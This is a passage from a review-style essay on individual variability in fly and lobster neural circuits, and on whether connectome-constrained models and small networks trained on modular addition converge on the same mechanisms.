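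Sampling fewer channels may suit a larger population of Kenyon cells. In theory, the cells' responses to different odours are most distinct when each cell samples some intermediate number of channels. When Schlegel and colleagues put the observed cell counts and connections into an existing model, this optimal number was lower for FlyWire's larger population of KCg-m cells than for the hemibrain's.

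Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the brain compensates for a developmental disturbance by changing one parameter, the number of channels per cell. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two flies, and nobody tested whether either could smell or learn normally. It also conflicts with earlier experiments in which researchers genetically increased the number of Kenyon cells. In those experiments, the projection neurons grew more terminals and the Kenyon cells grew slightly more input branches, which suggests more channels per cell. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the conflict may be explained by the timing and nature of the disturbance and the types of Kenyon cell affected.

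The shortage of inputs might also be an error in the map. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (Cheng, Charng and colleagues, 2025) compares the hemibrain with an earlier partial reconstruction of the brain that FlyWire maps. Gamma cells, the class that includes KCg-m, had 1.94 times as many input branches in the hemibrain, and Cheng and colleagues treat the lower count as a sign of incomplete data. I think a real difference is more likely, because the other two classes of Kenyon cell had similar counts in both datasets, so the reconstruction would have to be missing branches mainly from gamma cells. Zheng, Li and colleagues, who made the reconstruction, also report in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (2022) that they traced each sampled cell's branches in the input region to completion.

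### Random inputs, with exceptions

Even if two flies had the same number of Kenyon cells, the cells would have different inputs, because chance largely determines which projection neurons each one contacts. A Kenyon cell in one fly therefore needn't have an exact counterpart in another. The flies share something closer to a set of connection probabilities, since some channels connect to many more Kenyon cells than others. Each Kenyon cell contacts projection-neuron terminals with about five claw-shaped branches, and it fires only when several of its inputs are active together. The review *Drosophila olfaction* describes two suggested advantages of this random mixing, which are that it may make odours easier to tell apart and that it may provide arbitrary patterns that the fly can learn to give meaning to.

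The early evidence for random wiring came from small samples. As Zheng and colleagues recount, one experiment traced the inputs of a single Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and found no structure except that some channels connected more often than others. A complete map of one larva's mushroom body, which has only about 100 Kenyon cells per side, showed no other structure either.

Zheng and colleagues then traced 1,356 Kenyon cells with 7,102 claws in one adult, and simulated 10,000 networks that connected each claw to a random terminal. In the real brain, one group of channels, nearly all of which respond mainly to food odours, supplied 1,916 claws, compared with an average of 1,422 (standard deviation 36) in the random networks. These channels also converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than they would by chance, probably because their axons branch close together, so a Kenyon cell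 that reaches one is likely to reach another.

In that brain, gamma cells showed little structure. Cheng and colleagues found more in the hemibrain, where gamma cells favoured a different set of channels, including some that respond to pheromones. When they reduced the hemibrain data to the sample size of the 200-fly experiment, the wiring looked random. They estimate that detecting the structure takes at least 80 to 100 cells of a class, and that even all the gamma cells are not enough if half their connections are missing. So the earlier studies could rule out a rigid wiring plan but not a moderate bias. But *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* used a large dataset and still found no departure from random sampling in Kenyon cells that receive visual input.

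The biases probably don't come from what a fly has smelled. Hayashi, MacKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Mushroom body input connections form independently of sensory activity in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that these connections develop without sensory activity. How the biases affect the fly is less clear, because the two groups that simulated their effects didn't test them by rewiring a living fly. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the biased network told odours apart less well than a random one, except when all the signal came through the favoured, mostly food-related channels. Cheng and colleagues instead concluded from their simulations that the biased wiring improves sensitivity and discrimination.

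### Many lobster circuits, one rhythm

The classic demonstration of degeneracy comes from the lobster, where a small circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modeled this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to nearly overwhelming. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

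They then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the simulated circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the animals' range. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses could take any strength tested, including zero. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in the real animal. Even among circuits whose features matched to within 10%, most synapses varied over the whole range of strengths.

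The simulations show that very different circuits can produce the same rhythm, but not that the circuits of real lobsters differ this much. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements that make such variation plausible: the membrane properties of the same identified neuron vary severalfold in different crustaceans. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary so widely.

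Two circuits that behave alike under the conditions tested may also differ under others. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, make the real circuit produce several other patterns. Prinz and colleagues note that requiring a model to produce these too could rule out many solutions. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such hidden differences "cryptic" and says that disturbing the circuits can expose them. For example, a pulse of current may shift the timing of two apparently identical rhythms by different amounts.

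### Lopsided wiring and straight walking

Linneweber and colleagues (2020) found that chance differences in wiring can affect behaviour. They put single flies on a platform surrounded by water, between two black stripes that the flies could see but not reach. The flies walked back and forth between the stripes, some along a narrow path and others more widely. Each fly kept its own style, with correlations of about 0.75 between tests on different days. But the style wasn't inherited. The offspring of the flies that walked straightest and of those that wandered most behaved alike and varied as much as their parents' generation, and highly inbred flies were no more uniform.

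The researchers suspected the dorsal cluster neurons, whose axons cross to the other side of the brain and end in either the medulla or the lobula. *Mutual inhibition among postmitotic neurons regulates robustness of brain wiring in Drosophila* (Langen et al., 2013) had shown that these neurons affect where one another's axons end, through signalling that amplifies small initial differences. *What makes each of us unique?* reports that flies have 22 to 68 of these neurons, of which 6 to 23 reach the medulla.

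Linneweber and colleagues measured the behaviour of 103 flies and then imaged their brains. The more the wiring into the medulla differed between left and right, the straighter the fly walked (the correlation between asymmetry and deviation from a straight path was −0.67). A correlation this strong would almost never appear by chance in 103 flies, even though the study compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy, which makes 1,332 pairs, enough for some weaker correlations to appear by chance.

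The wiring predicts behaviour, but something else could cause both. A fly with lopsided dorsal cluster neurons might also have another asymmetry that steers it. To test this, the researchers blocked the neurons' output with a toxin. The flies oriented less well, and the correlation between wiring and walking fell to −0.002, so the relationship depends on the neurons' output.

Silencing the neurons does not show that making them more asymmetric would help a fly walk straighter. In the preprint, the researchers tested this indirectly by covering one eye of the 20 flies that had strayed most, and those flies then walked straighter. Flies chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to average on a second test anyway, but the group of 79 as a whole also improved. However, covering an eye changes the brain's input without changing its wiring. The published version reports a more direct test,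 in which inducing asymmetry in the dorsal cluster neurons was enough to improve orientation.

Both kinds of evidence are necessary. An intervention shows that a circuit can affect behaviour, but the change it makes is often much larger than any natural difference, and switching off nearly any visual circuit would affect behaviour. The correlation shows that the differences among ordinary flies are large enough to matter. *What makes each of us unique?* calls this work the first causal demonstration that random variation in brain wiring produces individual differences in behaviour.

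### A preference between two unpleasant smells

Churgin and colleagues gave genetically identical flies a choice between two odours that flies generally avoid. After recording each fly's preference, they measured calcium levels in its antennal lobe, where receptor neurons from the antenna pass their signals to projection neurons. Calcium rises when neurons are active.

| What they measured | Flies | Share of variation in preference explained |
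|---|---|---|
| Receptor neuron activity | 35 | 3% (no better than chance) |
| Projection neuron activity, flies used to fit the model | 47 | 15% |
| Projection neuron activity, new flies | 22 | 31% |
| Projection neuron activity, all flies | 69 | 20% |
| Synaptic protein density, flies used to fit the model | 22 | 22% |
| Synaptic protein density, new flies | 31 | 8% (not significant) |
| Synaptic protein density, all flies | 53 | 9% |

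The projection neurons predicted preference mainly through the difference in activity between two odour channels. This difference also predicted preference in new flies tested weeks later, which is good evidence that the link is real, although its size is uncertain. Churgin and colleagues estimate that activity would explain 46% of the variation in preference if measurements were free of noise and drift, with a 90% interval from 6% to 90%. To check whether the activity merely reflected the odours each fly had just met, they exposed 27 other flies to the same sequences of odours. The model couldn't recover those sequences from the flies' brain activity.

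Because the receptor neurons didn't predict preference and the projection neurons did, the researchers looked at the synapses between them. They measured the density of Bruchpilot, a protein at the sites where receptor neurons release their transmitter. This structural evidence is weaker, because the result for new flies alone could easily be chance (p = 0.13) and the combined result (p = 0.031) includes the flies used to choose the predictor.

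Churgin and colleagues then built a model of the antennal lobe with 3,062 spiking neurons, using connections from the hemibrain. They varied the model at random in several ways and looked for the pattern seen in real flies, which differ from one another mostly by whole channel, whatever the odour. Varying synapse density channel by channel reproduced this pattern, but that only served as a check on the model because the variation was organized by channel from the start. Resampling the receptor neurons in each channel also reproduced it, which is more informative. Resampling the local neurons that link channels mostly failed to reproduce it, and so did random spike timing. The connection from receptor to projection neurons is therefore a plausible source of individuality. But Churgin and colleagues didn't alter those synapses in a living fly to see whether its preference changed, so their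 causal evidence is weaker than Linneweber and colleagues'.

They list other correlations of this kind. For example, the number of synapses between two types of neuron correlates with how much a male sings in courtship, and flies with misplaced branches in another group of neurons tend to take off more slowly.

### Why the average fly is a poor guide to any one fly

Averaging across animals can remove a feature that affects behavior. Suppose one fly has 8 dorsal cluster axons in the left medulla and 16 in the right, and another has 16 and 8. Their average is a symmetrical brain with 12 on each side, which we'd expect to steer worse than either real one. Similarly, if a rhythm needs either a strong synapse A with a weak synapse B or the reverse, averaging one circuit of each kind gives two medium synapses, which may not produce the rhythm. Prinz and colleagues warn that averaging treats differences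 between animals as experimental noise, when they may be an essential property of the nervous system.

From an average, we can still learn which cell types a fly is likely to have, which strong edges to expect, and how often a Kenyon cell samples each odour channel. In *Shedding Light on Inter-Individual Variability of Olfactory Circuits in Drosophila*, Rihani and Sachse (2022) consider pooled data well suited to mapping such shared properties. A description of a strain can also include how much its flies vary. Rihani and Sachse note that genes influence how widely flies vary in their tendency to turn left or right.

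Predicting one fly's behaviour requires measurements from that fly, and even those measurements leave much of it unexplained. Projection neuron activity accounts for 20% of the variation, so predicting from it reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average for every fly. Predicting from the visual neurons, where the correlation is −0.67, reduces the error by about 26%.

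Some of the remaining variation in behaviour has little to do with the wiring a fly develops. Rihani and Sachse report that feeding flies a drug that blocks serotonin production made their odour preferences more alike. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026, *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*) trained thousands of flies from 90 genetic backgrounds under extremely uniform conditions. In a commentary on that work, *How experience shapes individuality*, Hassan (2026) reports that learning changed how much the flies differed, even with genes and environment held constant.

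## Do models built on the fly's wiring all work the same way?

Researchers can build many computer models with a fly's wiring and train each one to find the values that the connectome doesn't supply. If the trained models all work the same way, the wiring and the task together determine the mechanism; otherwise, even a perfect wiring diagram is compatible with several mechanisms.

### One wiring diagram, fifty trained models

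The best-studied case is flyvis, a model of the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined reconstructions of parts of the optic lobe into one local wiring plan for 64 cell types. They repeated that plan across a grid of 721 columns, which gave 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

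A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly a neuron responds. In flyvis, the weight of a connection is

w = α × σ × N

where N is the synapse count from the connectome, σ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition (inferred mostly from gene expression), and α is the strength of a single synapse, which training sets. All connections between the same two cell types share one α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are therefore always twice as strong as five, but training decides how they compare with synapses from another type. There are 604 of these strengths. Each cell type also has a trainable response time and resting level, which adds 130 more parameters (one giant cell type counts as two) and brings the total to 734. If every neuron could connect to every other with its own weight, a network of this size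 would have over two billion.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model on clips from an animated film to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image moves. A small decoder network estimates the flow from the activity of 34 cell types. The decoder receives activity from only one instant at a time, so any comparison between past and present has to happen in the part of the model built from fly wiring.

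All 50 models started training from the same parameter values. The differences between them presumably come from other random choices, such as the order of the clips and how each clip was flipped and rotated. The models may therefore vary less than 50 models trained from different starting values would.

### Where the models agree and where they split

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their models without recordings of neurons, so they could test them against 26 published studies of real neurons. Many visual neurons respond mainly to brightening (ON cells) or to darkening (OFF cells). The median response across the models had the correct preference for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established one, and the best model was right for 30. In the models, as in the fly, T4 cells were selective for moving bright edges and T5 cells for moving dark edges, while the cells that feed them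 showed no preference for direction.

Training was hardly needed to predict the ON and OFF preferences, since models with the same wiring but random parameters also predicted them accurately. Those models predicted direction preferences poorly, and even the trained models differed in the direction preferences they produced. Real T4c cells, one of four T4 subtypes, prefer upward motion. The simulated T4c cells preferred upward motion in one group of trained models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third.

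The two direction-selective groups of models use mirror-image mechanisms. A T4c cell receives fast excitation from the middle of its field of view and inhibition from Mi4 on one side and Mi9 on the other. In real flies, Mi4 is an ON cell, meaning it responds to brightening, and it inhibits T4c from above. A bright edge moving up reaches the middle before the top, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives, whereas an edge moving down triggers the inhibition first and produces only a weak response. In the models that prefer downward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped their ON and OFF preferences, so a bright edge triggers inhibition from below, through Mi9.

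Both arrangements can work because training adjusts the decoder along with the rest of the model, so the decoder can learn to treat T4c activity as a sign of either direction. But each unit in flyvis represents a known cell, so a model whose T4c cells prefer downward motion is a wrong model of the fly, even if it estimates optic flow well. In an ordinary network, where units don't represent known cells, we might treat two units swapping roles as a relabelling.

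### Why wiring alone leaves activity open

Circuits with the same connectome can behave differently if their synapses differ in strength. For example, a group of neurons might excite one another through 20 synapses. If each synapse returns 4% of the group's activity at every step, the loop returns 80% and the activity fades. At 5% per synapse the activity persists indefinitely, and at 6% it grows.

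In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran describes a more general test, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that represents a real nervous system. The two networks have identical connections but differ in the properties of their neurons and synapses. Beiran reports that the connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics, even when the networks perform a specific task.

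How much the wiring determines a model's activity depends on the circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of their neurons from their connections and the task. With only a list of which neurons connect, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Flyvis falls between these two conditions because synapse counts give relative connection strengths for each pair of cell types but not absolute ones.

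Recordings from a few neurons can determine much of what the wiring alone does not. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found that they could infer the activity of unrecorded neurons from the connectome and recordings of a small set of neurons. Similarly, if we keep only the flyvis models in which T4c prefers upward motion, the remaining models also have the correct ON and OFF preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

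### Lower task error does not reliably pick the right model

Without recordings, an obvious way to choose among the models is by task performance. Lappalainen and colleagues found some support for this, since models with lower error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs (r = 0.60).

| T4c cells in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
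| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| Have no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The differences are very small. According to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), a network that always reports no motion scores 5.77. The correct group improves on that score by 0.473, but it beats the group with the opposite preference by only 0.019, or 4% of that improvement. When the same paper recomputed the errors of the ten best models, the results differed from the stored values by 0.07 on average, more than the whole range in the table.

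Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested this selection rule by training new ensembles under nominally identical conditions. The new models performed about equally well, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the tuning of real neurons, and small changes in measured performance could change the groups' ranking. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.60, because lower error can go with better tuning on average across 50 models even if the group with the lowest error is not the correct one.

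The models' ranking by stored error may also partly reflect clips they had already seen in training. In *FlyHack*, a set of tests on the 50 released models, Dhawan (2026) could not establish which clips had been used to train them. The most likely reconstruction of the training set includes 11 of the 16 clips in the original evaluation set.

### Silencing the motion cells

T4 and T5 are the first cells in the fly's visual system that respond selectively to the direction of motion. Dhawan silenced all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each model and tested it on eight clips of moving stripes. The response to a clip counted as reproduced if the decoded direction stayed within 45° of the intact model's, the speed signal was between half and twice its usual size, and overall activity did not grow uncontrollably.

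Forty of the 50 models reproduced at most two of the eight clips, and 18 of those reproduced none. Eight others still reproduced three or four, and two reproduced six. Dhawan had predicted before the test that every model would fail on at least six clips. A researcher who happened to train one of the two models that reproduced six clips would have concluded that T4 and T5 were nearly dispensable for this behaviour.

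The test doesn't show exactly how the models depend on T4 and T5, because these cells also supply eight of the decoder's 34 inputs. Silencing them could therefore damage the behaviour by disrupting the decoder, even if the rest of the circuit still computed motion. The ten less affected models must get usable motion signals from other cells. Lappalainen and colleagues had noted that several other cell types in flyvis, such as TmY3, might respond selectively to moving bright edges. These are plausible candidates, but Dhawan didn't test whether they explain the exceptions.

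### Searching for a small sufficient circuit

Dhawan also asked which cell types are enough to give T4 and T5 their tuning. The search began with only 21 types switched on: the light receptors, the first layer of cells behind them, and T4 and T5. It then added whichever type helped most, one at a time, until at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes passed a tuning test or 15 types had been tried.

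To pass, a subtype had to prefer a direction within 45° of its direction in the intact model and keep at least half its direction selectivity. That selectivity is

(R_pref − R_null) / (|R_pref| + |R_null|)

where R_pref is the response to motion in the preferred direction and R_null the response to motion the opposite way.

The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, after adding between 3 and 15 types. Every one of these sets included Mi1, and all but two included TmY15. Mi4 appeared in 17 of them and Mi9 in 16, while the other types varied from model to model. You couldn't tell from one set that Mi1 is in every successful set and Mi9 is not. Two sets would both include Mi9 about 40% of the time, so comparing two would often mislead as well.

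Dhawan also tested the standard account of the fly's motion pathway, which comes from anatomy and experiments. Adding the pathway's 11 remaining cell types to the core met the criterion in only 4 of the 50 models. Random sets of the same size did far worse, almost never restoring the tuning of even one subtype. The standard pathway therefore contains relevant cells, but most of the models also rely on others.

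Dhawan describes three weaknesses in the tuning test:

- It compares each model with itself instead of with a fly. Only 190 of the 400 preferred directions in the intact models fell within 45° of the real ones (random directions would give 100), so a set can succeed by restoring the wrong tuning.
- The selectivity index reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the cell's response to the opposite direction is zero or negative. This happened in 140 of the 400 cases, and the index can't distinguish between them.
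- It ignores the size of the response. Responses of 10 and −1 give an index of 1, and so do responses of 0.01 and −0.001.

The last of these mattered a lot. The search had succeeded in six of the ten models with the lowest stored error. When Dhawan also required the difference between the two responses to be between half and twice its normal size, only two of the six sets still passed. So 25 in 50 is best read as the success rate under a lenient test. The 25 failures are uncertain too, because a search that adds one type at a time can miss types that work only in combination.

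Dhawan found no link between the stored task error and the results of either the search or the silencing, so the models that differ in these ways can't be dismissed as badly trained.

Models that performed similarly in training also sometimes behaved differently on new inputs. In the reverse-phi illusion, a pattern switches between dark and bright as it moves, and flies see it moving backwards. At one speed, 46 of the 50 models reversed the direction too. At a slightly lower speed only 25 did, although 49 handled ordinary motion correctly at both speeds. On another illusion, the models mostly agreed with one another but not with the fly. Flies turn in response to certain stationary patterns of graded brightness. For each of the two versions of the pattern, only three models gave the fly's response, and none gave it for both. Agreement across training runs is therefore evidence of what this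 wiring and task produce, but the fly may behave differently.

### Nine versions of the fly's compass

Flyvis is built on a single wiring diagram, and its makers compared the model with recordings from other flies. In *How a tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI* (2024), Lappalainen calls it lucky that one fly's brain is strikingly similar to another's. In *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) tested whether the brains are similar enough for a trained model to work on another fly's wiring.

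Yad and Nabila chose the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing. Its neurons are arranged like the points of a compass, and a bump of activity moves around them as the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stops, even in darkness. They extracted this circuit of just over 400 neurons from the hemibrain, FlyWire, male and BANC connectomes. They also added five alternative versions of the same flies' circuits, each differing in one step of the reconstruction.

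To compare two versions, they worked out each neuron's compass position from its connections. For every pair of cell groups, they then calculated what share of the synapses joins neurons 0° apart, 45° apart and so on. The distance for each pair is half the sum of the absolute differences in these shares. For example, if the shares are 50%, 30% and 20% in one version and 40%, 40% and 20% in the other, the distance is 0.1. The overall distance between the two versions is the average across all pairs, with more weight on the stronger pathways.

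| What changed | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering of connections, same fly | 0.022 (male), 0.038 (FlyWire) |
| Proofreading release, same fly | 0.000 (male), 0.104 (BANC) |
| Synapse-detection software, same fly | 0.084 and 0.090 (FlyWire) |
| The fly | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing the software that finds synapses in FlyWire's images changed the measured wiring by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies. Three other distance measures gave figures from 56% to 115%. This fits the evidence from Schlegel and colleagues' noise model that much of the variation in measured connection strength is technical, and it tests the idea more directly because both versions describe the same brain.

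This doesn't mean that 80% of the difference between flies is technical. Yad and Nabila compared synapse detectors in only one fly, and one of the two detectors is an older program. The distances between flies also reflect both biology and method, since only the male and the hemibrain were reconstructed with methods from the same family. Those two were 0.117 apart, slightly farther than the hemibrain and FlyWire, which different groups reconstructed, so a shared method doesn't make two flies' circuits look the same.

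### Why the trained compasses failed on other wirings

Yad and Nabila next trained networks on each of the four flies' wirings. Each network received a heading briefly and had to hold it for 40 steps. As in flyvis, the synapse counts were fixed and training determined the strengths, with one gain (a multiplier on a neuron's output) for each neuron or for each cell type. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors between 0.3° and 1.6°.

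Of these 36 networks, 31 stored the heading the same way. Their activity formed a ring with a position for every heading, and it returned quickly to the ring when disturbed. The task favours a ring because it requires storing an angle, but the wiring also contributed. In pilot tests, networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring held the heading to within 5° but stored it on a distorted loop that failed the test for a ring.

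Yad and Nabila then moved each trained network's parameters, neuron by neuron, onto the other flies' wirings. Every combination failed, with median errors of 82° to 92°, where guessing gives 90°. The same procedure worked when they mapped a network back onto its own wiring, so poor matching of neurons doesn't explain the failures. A mismatch in the overall strength of the weights doesn't explain them either, since the best uniform rescaling reduced the median error only from 87° to 83°.

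This failure was to be expected because the networks were so finely tuned. To hold any heading, a bump must stay wherever it is put. The fraction of a small displacement along the ring that remains after one step must therefore be almost exactly 1, as it typically was in the trained networks. If a change in the weights lowers that fraction to 0.99 around some resting position, the bump drifts towards that position, covering 1% of the remaining distance at each step. After 40 steps it has covered about a third of the distance (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), so a heading stored 45° from the resting position is off by about 15°.

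This calculation is simplified, but the measured errors are of the same size. Scaling all the weights up or down by 1% raised the error from about 1° to between 10° and 28°. Switching to a differently filtered version of the same male fly's wiring, at a distance of only 0.022, raised it to between 13° and 74°. Any two flies differ by much more than that, so the failed transplants show that these models are fragile, but they are weak evidence about whether the flies' own compass circuits work differently.

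Yad and Nabila got a more informative test by making the networks less fragile. They trained new ones while randomly disturbing their weights and activity, which made them less accurate (about 12° of error on their own wiring at a moderate level of noise). They then moved these networks to other wirings and refitted only about 30 gains, one for each cell type.

| Difference between the wirings | Median error before refitting | After refitting | Share ending below 30° |
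|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, same fly | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 83° | 61° | 33% |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° | 21% |

Refitting repaired only the small differences. The remaining error rose with the distance between the wirings, and changing the synapse detector did about as much damage as changing the fly. A model that fails on a second connectome may fail because of the software that found the synapses. These results are exploratory, with three networks for each of seven wirings, and the refitting was deliberately limited. Yad and Nabila cite earlier work by Biswas and colleagues, who fitted an ideal ring to each of the four connectomes separately by rescaling a few cell types. Every fly may have good settings, even if those learned on one fly are a poor starting point for finding them on another.

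Living flies hold their heading despite wiring differences far larger than 1%, so they can't all depend on exactly the same synapse strengths. Each fly might adjust its synapses to suit its own wiring, or its compass might be less exact and use vision to correct errors. Recordings from 15 flies give some support to the second idea. Over 40 seconds, the mean squared drift between the bump and the true heading was about eight times larger in darkness than with a bright landmark. Yad and Nabila didn't compare this drift with their models', and they suggest that a proper comparison will require a connectome and activity recordings from the same fly.

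## Do small networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Researchers can reverse-engineer networks trained on small mathematical tasks almost completely, so they can compare the mechanisms of two such networks more easily than those of two fly-brain models, whose exact mechanisms are unknown. The best-studied task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock, three hours after 10 is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3.

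### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how small transformers solve this task. The network gives each number a position on a circle and adds the angles. For modulus n and frequency k, the number t is at an angle of 360° × kt/n. With modulus 12 and frequency 1, the numbers are 30° apart and in order, as on a clock face. With frequency 5, each number is 150° further round than the one before, so the order around the circle becomes 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on, but adding the angles still gives the right answer.

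| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of 10 | 300° | 60° |
| Angle of 3 | 90° | 90° |
| Sum of the angles | 390°, the same as 30° | 150° |
| Number at that angle | 1 | 1 |

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/n), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. With frequency 1 alone, the wrong answers 0 and 2 score 0.87, close to the right answer's 1. At frequency 5 they score −0.87. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 1. Real networks combine several frequencies because doing so widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

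Two training runs can therefore use the same method with different frequencies. Modulus 59, a common choice in these studies, allows 29 distinct frequencies, so there are 3,654 ways to pick three. A researcher can't undo this difference with a rotation, as they can for the rotated residual streams that McCann found in language models retrained from a new seed. No rotation turns a frequency-1 circle into a frequency-5 circle, because each number has different neighbours on the two circles. If one network represented the twelve numbers only at frequency 1 and another only at frequency 5, the CKA between their representations would be exactly 0, even though both networks add in the same way.

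*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains each neuron's final frequency as the result of a lottery decided by the random seed. Each neuron starts with a little of every frequency, and the frequency with the smallest initial mismatch in phase (the offset of its waves) outgrows the rest. The proof assumes that neurons don't affect one another and that all frequencies start equally strong, so real training may be messier.

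### From addition to permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining elements in which every step can be undone. Another is rearranging five objects and then rearranging them again. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn a generalised version of the rotation method for all such operations. Each element becomes a matrix, which in modular addition is a rotation, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix, and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is highest for the right answer.

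A group has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations, just as a clock has several frequencies. The simplest one for rearrangements is the sign, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces the rearrangement and −1 if an odd number does. Multiplying the signs of two rearrangements gives the sign of the answer, but this only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60, so a network also needs a more informative representation.

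Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on these 120 rearrangements, changing only the seed. Networks most often learned two representations, typically the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. Other networks learned different representations or more than two, and one of the six available never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but found only a loose tendency to do so. Networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one that performs better for the same total size of weights.

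"A Toy Model of Universality" reports results for seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each. Every network fitted the same general method, but the particular representations varied between networks, so the paper favours weak universality over strong.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that even the method can differ. They called the rotation method the "clock". Adding two angles requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can multiply, because it scales one vector by a number computed from others, but a ReLU layer cannot do so directly. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention pattern with a constant one, the network still learned to add, apparently by another method, which they called the "pizza".

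A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the ordinary clock face, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint lies inside the circle at 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, the position of 1. ReLU units can approximately double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this in real networks. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they confirmed the doubling by checking the layer's output for every input, but did not explain how the whole layer does it.

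The pizza method works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre, which gives a strong signal, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 away. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint exactly at the centre, so this circle can't distinguish them. Using several frequencies helps because each one arranges the numbers on a different circle, where different pairs are opposite. In one network with modulus 59, Zhong and colleagues measured 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three.

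The score for the right answer should therefore depend on the distance between the two inputs in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this with "distance irrelevance", which was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. When they mixed the two kinds of attention, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock as the share of real attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The method thus depended heavily on the network's design, so these results are less informative about retraining the same design.

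Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy counted as circular under a strict criterion. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still calls the circle a robust regularity, citing seven studies, including the one that reported this 34%.

### The case for a single algorithm

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that universality holds on a task where it had seemed to fail by the end of 2023. The task was one of the simplest that researchers had studied by then.

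*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the method networks learn for modular addition to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, to find 10 + 3 modulo 12, first divide the sum by 3. The remainder is 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing the sum by 4 also leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists.

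This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no factors to divide by. But a neuron tuned to one frequency can narrow down the answer in a similar way, because it is active only when the answer lies in a certain stretch of that frequency's circle. With modulus 12, a stretch of the frequency-1 circle might contain 0, 1 and 2, and a stretch of the frequency-5 circle might contain 8, 1 and 6. Again, only 1 is in both. McCracken and colleagues tested clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, with one to four layers and many seeds and settings, and found that they all fit this description.

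Their theory also helps explain why the frequencies vary. They prove that the number of random frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five random frequencies are enough for modulus 59, and seven for modulus 590. Here, "enough" means at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Most small sets of frequencies work, so the task hardly constrains which ones a network learns.

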